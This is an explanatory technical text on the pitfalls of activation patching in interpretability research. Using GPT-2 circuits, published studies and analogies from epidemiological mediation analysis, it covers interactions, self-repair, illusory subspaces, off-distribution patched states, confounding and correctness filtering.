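Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts:

| Heads noised | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head lowers the logit difference less than noising the circuit alone does, and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues observed something similar in 2024 when they removed connections instead of heads. The effects of the two groups would total 6.19 if they were additive, but the cross-interaction is −2.52 (the small discrepancy is due to rounding). The other 118 heads favour the right name when the circuit is intact but the wrong one when it is noised, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

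The figure of 3.68 is the total effect. The two prompts in a pair share a template and end in the same word, and only attention heads move information between positions, so when every head has its ABC activation, the last position computes exactly what it would on the ABC prompt. By noising, the circuit accounts for 4.75, or 129% of the total effect. By denoising, it accounts for 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61%. The circuit's share therefore depends on whether it is measured by noising or denoising, even though researchers selected its heads to explain the whole behaviour.

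The second case comes from the Greater-Than task, where the outcome is the average logit of the valid year endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP1 (the MLP in layer 1) lowered the outcome by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who measured each layer separately and added the results would underestimate their joint effect by about a fifth.

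This result also corrects how Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the Greater-Than circuit when they mapped it in 2023. They described its early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. In a chain, ablating an early layer removes part of the later layers' input, so cross-interactions should be negative. They are negative for MLP0 with each of the next three layers (−0.286, −0.391 and −0.361) and slightly negative for MLP1 with MLP3 (−0.039). But MLP2 has a positive cross-interaction with MLP3 (0.134) as well as with MLP1. MLP2 therefore seems to do some of the same work as MLP1 and MLP3, which the separate ablations could not show.

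Cross-interactions between individual IOI heads similarly fit the published account. The S-Inhibition Heads use what the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads detect, and the cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a head from one of those three groups. The strongest is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. Noising L5H5 alone causes a drop of 1.08, but the drop is only 0.58 if L8H6 is already noised.

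The sign of a cross-interaction (xINT) can mislead, however, when a head harms performance. The Negative Name Movers depend on the S-Inhibition Heads for their harmful effect. When L8H6 is noised, the effect of L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Because a harmful effect that moves towards zero counts as a positive change, all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover have positive cross-interactions, which would normally suggest that one head can replace the other. A positive xINT therefore can't be read as redundancy without checking the signs of the separate effects.

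### Self-repair

Cross-interaction can arise even if the later layers only add up what they receive. Suppose Y = A + B, where A is normally 1 and B is normally 0, but B switches to 1 whenever A is removed. Noising A alone leaves Y at 1 because B rises to 1. Noising B alone also leaves Y at 1 because B is already 0. Noising both lowers Y from 1 to 0, so xINT is 1.

When one component is knocked out, others can compensate for it. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect, a name that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the standard example, knocking out all three Name Mover Heads barely hurts GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task. Because of self-repair, the measured effect of noising a head is the drop in performance that remains after the rest of the model has responded. This is the right quantity for predicting what happens if someone removes the head, but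 it can differ greatly from what the head contributes when nobody interferes.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured which heads respond to the loss of the Name Movers, and the results do not match the labels well:

| Head | Published role | Effect of noising it, Name Movers intact | Effect of noising it, Name Movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
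| L10H6 | Backup | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | Backup | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly change, although Wang and colleagues described all three as behaving like Name Movers. This may be because they chose backup heads whose direct effect on the logits was above a threshold after the knockout, and a head that contributed steadily before and after it could pass that test. They also replaced activations with averages and counted only direct effects, so the two sets of measurements are not fully comparable.

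L10H7, which nobody classed as a backup head, has the largest response in the table. It normally lowers the score of the right name, but without the Name Movers it raises that score slightly, a change of about 1.5. The cross-interactions of all eight backup heads with the Name Movers add up to only about 1.1. Much of the repair therefore seems to come from L10H7 no longer lowering the right name's score, a possibility that researchers would miss if they looked only for substitute heads.

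### What separate patches leave undecided

Researchers found these interactions by patching groups of components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines how much a researcher could have learned about the interactions by patching one component at a time.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes the output of each, a for A and b for B. Suppose also that B responds to A along a straight line, b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches A, B recomputes and the pair moves along this line. If the experimenter patches B, A stays at its clean value a₀ and only b changes. Separate patches therefore reach only two lines in the plane of possible states. The product

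(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero everywhere on both lines. A researcher can add any multiple of it to an explanation of the model without changing a single prediction about separate patches.

For example, suppose a₀ = 1 and B copies A, so b = a. Two competing explanations are Y = a + b and Y = a + b + 5(a − 1)(b − a).

| Experiment | a | b | Prediction of a + b | Prediction of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
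| No patch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 0, let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0, hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Only the last experiment separates the two explanations, and it requires control of both heads.

Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much remains undetermined if the researcher considers every polynomial up to degree 3. A cubic in two variables has 10 coefficients. Along one line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has 4. The two lines cross at the clean state, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 10 dimensions and leave 3, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five components there are 56 coefficients, and the five lines fix 16 dimensions, leaving 40, or 71.4%, undetermined.

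The 30% and 71% figures describe a set of possible explanations, not how often patching studies are wrong. They also assume that B's response to A is a straight line. If B responds through a normalisation step of the kind transformers use, the simplest undetectable term has degree 5. If the response is a softmax, no polynomial term is completely undetectable. Attention heads contain a softmax, so completely undetectable terms should be rare in practice.

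The team found none in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, in which they patched pairs of attention layers. They found only weak evidence. For each pair, they compared the average squared size of the product term on the states that joint patching reached with its size on the states that separate patching reached. It was more than ten times as large under joint patching in 171 of the 185 runs, so a disagreement about that term would be much easier to detect with joint patches. The team chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks, so the count is not an estimate of how common the problem is in general.

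### Testing one edge of the IOI circuit

The direct remedy is to run the missing experiments. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, with u₀ and v₀ for the clean outputs. The four-point contrast is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, v₀)] − [Y(u₀, v) − Y(u₀, v₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of patching B after A has changed, and the second is the effect of the same patch in the clean run. If T is zero, the two effects are equal. Patching A and B separately doesn't produce two of the four runs, Y(u, v) and Y(u, v₀), because B would recompute when A changed.

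Kadu and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small, with the four S-Inhibition Heads as A and the three Name Movers as B. They tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair of heads on each of three prompts, and kept 31 of the 36 cases after screening. In the median case, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Individual combinations could deviate more, and the largest contrast in each case had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

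A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts from eight templates met both of its criteria for a small contrast in every template. The first criterion required T to be below 0.10 logits, which is lenient given that the first result was 0.007. The second required T to be below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, and the templates' values were between 0.52% and 0.88%. The full range includes replacement outputs more extreme than any the prompts produced, and in the first experiment it was about 6.5 times the typical effect. By that ratio, a limit of 1% of the range is about 6.5% of the typical effect.

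The replication also included a control comparison, which was inconclusive. The team paired the same Name Movers with four early heads that have no known role in the task. For the published pairs, all 281 contrasts were more than ten times the numerical noise of the computation, but only 111 of 268 control contrasts were. Most of the control values were therefore too close to the noise to support a ratio. Because the preregistered plan required every criterion to be met, Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory. The missing comparison matters mainly for the claim that S-Inhibition Heads interact with Name Movers more than other heads do, and much less for the claim that the contrast is small, which rests on the published pairs alone. Even with clearer controls, a difference could have reflected layer rather than role, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition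 Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

The team also checked whether a model fitted to separate patches could have predicted these contrasts, and it could not. A cubic fitted to such data had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

### A small contrast and a large interaction

The two studies hold different things fixed, so the 2.62% change and the INT values for the same heads can both be right. They seem to contradict each other because L9H9's effect, for instance, is 89% smaller in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

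INT compares a head's effect on two different prompts. Everything outside the head changes between them, including the names in the text, the MLPs and the other 143 heads. The four-point contrast keeps the clean prompt and replaces the output of one S-Inhibition Head. The Name Mover's typical effect in that study, about 0.32 logits, is close to L9H9's noising effect of 0.294. The result therefore applies to the small effect that Name Movers have when the rest of the model is working normally, and shows that the replacement hardly changes it. The study does not measure the much larger effect that L9H9 has on an ABC prompt, where no other head supplies the name.

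The contrast also excludes the main way in which S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to influence Name Movers. According to Wang and colleagues, they change where the Name Movers attend, and so what the Name Movers write. Kadu and colleagues force the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, which blocks this influence. Cross-interaction includes it. If u and v are the corrupted outputs and v\* is what B writes of its own accord after A is patched, the definitions give

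xINT(A, B) = [Y(u, v\*) − Y(u, v₀)] − T.

The bracket is the effect of B's response to patching A. In the self-repair example, the bracket is 1 and T is 0, so the entire cross-interaction comes from B's response. A small T shows that later layers combine two fixed outputs almost additively, but T can be small even when one head depends heavily on the other.

Pairwise measurements of L9H9 confirm that INT can be large without any one pair having a large interaction. L9H9's cross-interactions with the eight backup heads range from −0.014 to 0.146 and add up to about 0.32, while its cross-interaction with the whole bypass (INT with the sign changed) is 2.281. Those eight pairs therefore account for at most about a seventh of the interaction. The rest must involve other components, such as the other Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers, or groups of three or more. An experimenter could narrow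 down the source by switching the bypass from clean to corrupted a few heads at a time and measuring L9H9's effect after each step, although the share assigned to each head would depend on the order, as it does for the paths from drinking to blood pressure.

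## Patched activations the model would not produce itself

Noising a head gives it its corrupted activation while the paths that bypass it stay clean, a mixed state that neither prompt produces by itself. An experimenter can still compute the network's output in this state, but whether that output is informative about ordinary operation depends on positivity and consistency.

### The output of a mixed state

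*Applied mediation analyses* gives positivity for a mediator as P(M = m | C = c, A = a) > 0 for all a, c and m, where c stands for a person's characteristics. A single prompt fails this condition because one activation has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. The output of the mixed state is still well defined, because the later layers are functions that accept any vector of the right length.

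To draw conclusions about ordinary operation, researchers must also assume that the later layers process the mixed state in the way they process ordinary prompts. Suppose that M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one, and that

Y = M + B + 10 × ReLU(M − B − 0.5).

The ReLU term is 0 on both prompts, and the total effect is 2. Denoising sets M to 1 while B stays at 0, so the ReLU term contributes 5 and Y rises from 0 to 6. The PIE is therefore three times the total effect, mostly because of a neuron that neither prompt activates. The NIE is 1, so the interaction term is −5. These numbers are all correct, but the interaction comes from a neuron that plays no part in producing the behaviour. The bound from Vaidyanathan and colleagues limits the interaction by the distances that the component and its bypass move, and those distances also determine how far the mixed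 state lies from the two prompts.

In a transformer, no other prompt produces the mixture either. The stream that a head reads determines its output, and the same stream continues past the head, so no prompt can combine that stream with a different output. But later layers read only the sum of the stream and the head's output, and another prompt might produce a similar sum. How closely the patched stream resembles natural ones therefore matters for interpretation.

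Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that mixing coordinates from different natural states always produces another natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur separately. This condition is a geometric form of positivity, and it fails whenever some values of one coordinate never occur with some values of another. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

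### How far interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the problem for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of prompt to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space that change the output as intended when patched.

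Grant and colleagues compared the vectors altered by three methods with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of vectors as piles of earth and measures the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. For all three methods, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They caution that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

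Some divergence is harmless. If the next operation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, raising it from 3 to 8 also has no effect, even if 8 never occurs alongside the rest of that state. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that leaves Wh the same cannot mislead a researcher about the layer's output, but it can if the claim is about the individual products that add up to that output.

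Other divergences activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, a network uses four numbers to choose between class A and class B. One hidden unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network switches to class A although no other unit is active. Adding the same difference to the other class B state, (0, 0, 1, 1), also switches the decision, but through a unit that class A states normally activate. A researcher who recorded only the decisions would count both patches as successes. In an extended version of the network, the first patch gives class A in some contexts and an unexpected third class in others.

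The proposed remedy is an extra penalty during DAS training on the distance between each patched vector and an average of natural vectors that already have the values the patch is meant to set. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the success rate. In a small artificial task, training on the penalty alone instead of on behaviour reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. Across 30 training runs, alignments with smaller distances also worked better on classes they had not been trained on, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

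The penalty applies to harmless and harmful divergence alike. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it only lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to identify the harmful cases.

### Several ways to set one concept

Consistency requires each person to have a single potential outcome under each exposure. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, this usually fails because the exposure comes in several versions that researchers have not distinguished. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's point that exercise and liposuction can both lower body mass index (BMI) but may affect mortality differently. "The effect of lowering BMI" is ambiguous until someone specifies the method.

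The requirement is not absolute. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that versions may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the outcome. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that a strict reading would stop epidemiologists from treating states such as obesity as causes.

In a network, the intervention "set this head's output to this vector" has only one version, while "make the model treat Mary as the second name" has many. Interpretability researchers typically use "feature" for any meaningful information extractable from activations, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that this usage does not commit them to a real underlying factor. Calling something a feature therefore does not determine which activations an experimenter should change.

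In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) measured how much the choice matters. They patched GPT-2 small between IOI sentences that differed only in which name came first. They aimed to transfer the order of the names, which should make the model choose the wrong name. Every patch was at the last token, in or just after layer 8.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
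|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction in the stream that most affects the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among the MLP's neurons, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |

A fall of 100% means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name, and a negative value means that the patch strengthened it. The three patches to the stream have broadly similar effects, so they may count as versions of one treatment. The MLP results are harder to reconcile, because replacing all the neurons' activations slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name, while replacing them along a single direction removes almost half of it.

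### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x, so x reaches the output only through h₃. The activation h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The activation h₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

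To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter measures how far apart the two activations are along v and moves the original along v by that amount. If the source input is 5 and the original input is 1, the hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the original activation.

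| Patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as patching h₃ does, although it leaves h₃ at 1. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, and the effect on the output comes from h₂, which no input activates. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone does not change the output.

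This can easily happen in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. A matrix converts the activations of its 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers it adds to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. The MLP also lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which write the position signal to the stream, and the Name Movers, which read it, so its neurons vary with the signal even if the circuit does not use them. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the DAS direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar correction to the direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

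They also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the MLP has learned. In GPT-2 XL, patching along directions in the MLP layers could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. That effect likewise disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. They call such results an interpretability illusion and expect one in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

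### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the phenomenon will be common, but they call it a fact about the geometry of representations. Natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so in their view a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

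They argue that the test for illusions rejects even h₃ in the copying network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

That figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it restores the output to 5. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because its remaining part lies on the same line. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the copying network, which supports the reply's general point with a different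 argument. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions can affect the MLP's output instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure, and note that the percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate small changes. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components and that three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual-recall experiment for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only return the source prompt's answer. This criticism does not apply to the IOI directions,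 which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the MLP has no role in the task or contains two position signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that patching cannot rule out cancellation, and that rotating the axes of the copying network would make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They still consider cancellation unlikely, partly because the random weights gave the same result and partly because it would have to happen in many layers.

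The whole-MLP patch is the more relevant evidence for a claim about mediation, because it gives the MLP exactly the activations that the reordered sentence produces. These activations do not move the answer towards the wrong name. Patching along the DAS direction shows only that someone could control the answer through the MLP.

### Testing for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where the right explanation is known. They added hidden pathways to four language models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure none of the test prompts activated them. They could then switch a pathway off to see which successful patches depended on it.

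Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading patches. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it placed a patch that succeeded through a hidden pathway farther from natural activations than one that succeeded genuinely. Guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a hidden pathway. This weakens the case for remedies that only reduce distance at the patched location. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers worked better. On the same task, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on a hidden pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, counting only pathways that drive individual neurons outside their normal range.

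They then looked for the problem in unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. For standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range neurons, and none did when the patch replaced the whole stream at one position. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons when they barred it from the most obvious directions.

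These low rates are reassuring only about hidden pathways in which individual neurons leave their normal ranges. In the altered models, the same check caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The results also do not show how common the illusion is in the neurons inside an MLP, where Makelov and colleagues found it, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream.

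### Whole components, directions and learned features

A whole-component patch inserts an activation that the model produced on another prompt, so the only unnatural combination is between the component and its bypass. A subspace patch also creates a mixture inside the component, because part of the activation comes from one prompt and the rest from the other. The (3, 2, 1) in the copying network is such a mixture, and no input produces it. According to Makelov and colleagues, patching a subspace of the residual stream is safer than patching one inside an MLP, because every earlier contribution at that position must pass through the stream. This patch still creates a mixture within the stream.

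SAE features introduce a further difficulty, because an SAE does not reproduce an activation perfectly. If r is its reconstruction and e is the error, the original activation is

h = r + e.

Suppose an experimenter wants to change one feature from strength f to f′, and d is the direction that the SAE assigns to it. There are two ways to do this:

| Method | Activation inserted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
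| Insert the edited reconstruction | r + (f′ − f)d | Also removes the error e |
| Keep the error | h + (f′ − f)d | Changes only the direction d |

The first method can mix the feature's effect with the effect of losing e. For example, if the logit difference is normally 4, but 3 with the unedited reconstruction and 1 with the edited one, the apparent effect is 3, of which the edit accounts for only 2. Running the model on the unedited reconstruction separates the two effects. Grant and colleagues found that reconstructions diverge from natural activations even without edits, so this control run also puts the model in an unnatural state.

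Keeping the error avoids that problem but turns the edit into a shift along one direction, with the risks of any subspace patch. It also leaves behind whatever the SAE failed to capture. Even if the experimenter replaces every feature with its corrupted value, the result is

r(a') + e(a) = h(a') + [e(a) − e(a')],

which differs from the corrupted activation unless the errors are the same on both prompts. If the error contains information about the behaviour, that information stays clean and acts as a bypass within the component. A small effect from patching all the features therefore does not show that the component is unimportant.

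The choice of SAE also creates several versions of the same treatment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features of the larger SAE could also break down into combinations of features from the smaller one. Two researchers who use different SAEs to "turn off the feature" for a concept may therefore remove different vectors from the same activation and measure different effects.

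## Unmeasured confounding in patching studies

Researchers who insert the same vector can still be wrong about why it changes the output. Medical researchers can make a similar mistake because of confounders, which are common causes that make one variable look like a cause of another.

### Walking speed and heart disease

Knee replacement may improve quality of life by letting patients walk faster. If a trial assigns the surgery at random, nothing confounds the surgery with walking speed or with quality of life. But the trial does not assign walking speed. Heart disease could slow some patients down and also make their lives worse in ways unrelated to walking, and it would then confound the mediator with the outcome. Andrews and Didelez write the assumption that rules this out as

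Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a.

Among patients who had the surgery, the quality of life a patient would have at a given walking speed must not depend on how fast she actually walks. Suppose instead that half of these patients have heart disease, and that walking speed has no effect on quality of life at all:

| Patients who had surgery | Share walking at normal speed | Average quality of life |
|---|---|---|
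| With heart disease | 20% | 50 |
| Without heart disease | 80% | 70 |

Patients without heart disease make up 80% of the normal-speed walkers and 20% of the slow walkers, so average quality of life is 66 for normal-speed walkers and 54 for slow walkers. If surgery raises the share of normal-speed walkers from 25% to 50%, the mediational g-formula gives an indirect effect of 12 × 0.25 = 3 points, although the true indirect effect is 0. Researchers could remove the error by comparing patients with the same heart health, but only if they had recorded heart health.

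### What a patch removes

Earlier layers in a network can be confounders. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal.

Patching a whole component removes this kind of confounding because the experimenter sets the component's value, much as a trial might assign walking speeds. Suppose an earlier head outputs L, the component copies it (M = L), and the later layers read only L (Y = L). In ordinary runs, M predicts Y perfectly. When the experimenter replaces M with its corrupted value and leaves L clean, Y does not change, so the measured effect is correctly 0.

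This protection covers only claims about the vector that the experimenter sets (in a subspace patch, only the part of the activation that the patch changes), not claims about what the vector means. For example, it covers the claim that setting a head's output to its corrupted value lowers the logit difference, but not the claim that the head gives later layers information about which name is repeated. The second claim is about a concept, which the experimenter has not set separately from everything else the vector encodes.

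### Prompt pairs that change several things

A clean and a corrupted prompt usually differ in more than one respect, and a patch carries over every difference the component encodes. The patch's effect therefore may not show which difference matters. Similarly, if every patient who receives a knee treatment also receives physiotherapy, a trial can show that the combination works but not which part is responsible.

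In the IOI task, a single pair of prompts can differ in several ways at once. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses a "Position Swap" and a "Name Swap" as separate contrasts. The table compares these swaps with two other common ways to corrupt the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corruption | Names in order | Repeated name | First position of that name | Right answer |
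|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | Mary, John, John | John | Second | Mary |
| Position Swap | John, Mary, John | John | First | Mary |
| Name Swap | John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | John |
| Change only the last name | Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | John |
| ABC prompt | Anna, Tom, Peter | None | None | None |

Changing only the last name alters both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects for the S-Inhibition Heads and found that position accounted for about two thirds of the combined fall in logit difference. A study that changed only the last name would have measured just the combined fall.

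Some features cannot vary independently within a given design. In a valid sentence with only Mary and John, the right answer is always the name that does not repeat, so changing the repeated name also changes the answer. Changing only the repeated name requires a third name. Replacing John with Tom gives "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which changes the repeated name but keeps Mary as the answer.

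Prompt pairs that swap the names test something different from pairs that resample all of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the Induction Head L5H5 ranked second by noising when they used ABC prompts, which resample all the names, but outside the top 26 when they swapped the names. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so patching cannot reveal a signal that only marks the presence of a repetition. An ABC prompt removes the repetition, the original names and the right answer together, so L5H5's large effect cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adds that replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the indirect object to preferring it over a random name.

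The remedy is to vary one feature at a time, but researchers can only do this for features they have thought of. Joshi and colleagues point out, for example, that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show which of them a representation encodes.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Many studies discard the prompts that a model gets wrong before patching. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) counts how often a patch flips the model's answer, and prompts the model already gets wrong would distort that count. The filter typically kept 90–98% of pairs for IOI and gendered pronouns, but only 57–77% for Greater-Than. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the share dropped depends on the prompts and the scoring. A filter would drop under 1% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, 8% of those in *MIB* and about a fifth of those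 in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), where the model's accuracy was 79.7%.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the output, so the filter selects on the outcome. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the logit difference on half of all prompts and 0 on the other half, independently of each other, and Y = A + B − 1. Noising A removes whatever it adds. The four types of prompt are equally common:

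| A adds | B adds | Logit difference | Answer | Effect of noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Right | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Wrong | 0 |

Keeping only the prompts with right answers raises the average effect of noising A from 1 to 1.33. It also makes B look like a backup for A, although neither head responds to the other. Over all prompts, B contributes half the time whether or not A does. Among prompts with right answers, B contributes half the time when A does and every time when A does not. This false association is collider bias, which appears when researchers select on a common effect of two variables. Researchers can avoid the mistake by knocking out A and observing B on the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues did to find the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

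Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive a formula for the size of such a gap. If E is the effect on a prompt, and C is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, then

(average of E among right answers) − (average of E overall) = Cov(E, C) / P(C = 1).

In the example this is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. Pan and Pan derived the formula for tests of a model's written reasoning, but it is an algebraic identity, so it also holds for patching effects. The formula also implies a limit on the shift. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, a filter that keeps a share p of the prompts can shift the average by at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations of E. The limit is 0.23 standard deviations if the filter keeps 95% of prompts, 0.50 if it keeps 80% and 0.87 if it keeps 57%. Those are worst cases,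 but a shift of half a standard deviation would be large in the IOI circuit, where the denoising effects of most heads vary across prompts by more than their average size.

Pan and Pan measured the gap by changing one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. GLM-5.3 gave the new right answer on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was positive in all four models that made mistakes on the original problems, although two of the four confidence intervals included zero. Part of the gap arises because longer problems are harder in both versions. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of it in GLM-5.3. The gap may differ for patched activations, but researchers can measure it in their own study by also patching the prompts they discarded.

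The average over correct answers is a valid estimand for what a head contributes when the model succeeds, but it is of little use for explaining why the model fails, because the filter has removed the failures.

### Neurons chosen for their correlations

A model has too many neurons to patch in every combination, so researchers often start with the parts whose activity predicts the behaviour. Inference-time intervention, for example, steers a model by shifting the outputs of the attention heads from which a simple classifier best predicts the target concept. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces this selection rule with a causal score, partly because a prompt's topic, meaning and style affect many heads at once.

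Suppose that 20% of a model's continuations about politics are toxic, compared with 2% of those about cooking, and that one neuron is active whenever the topic is politics. The neuron's activation then predicts toxicity. Patching in its activation from a cooking prompt may also reduce toxicity, if the model then writes less about politics. That effect is real, but "toxicity neuron" would be the wrong name, because the neuron is just as active in non-toxic political text.

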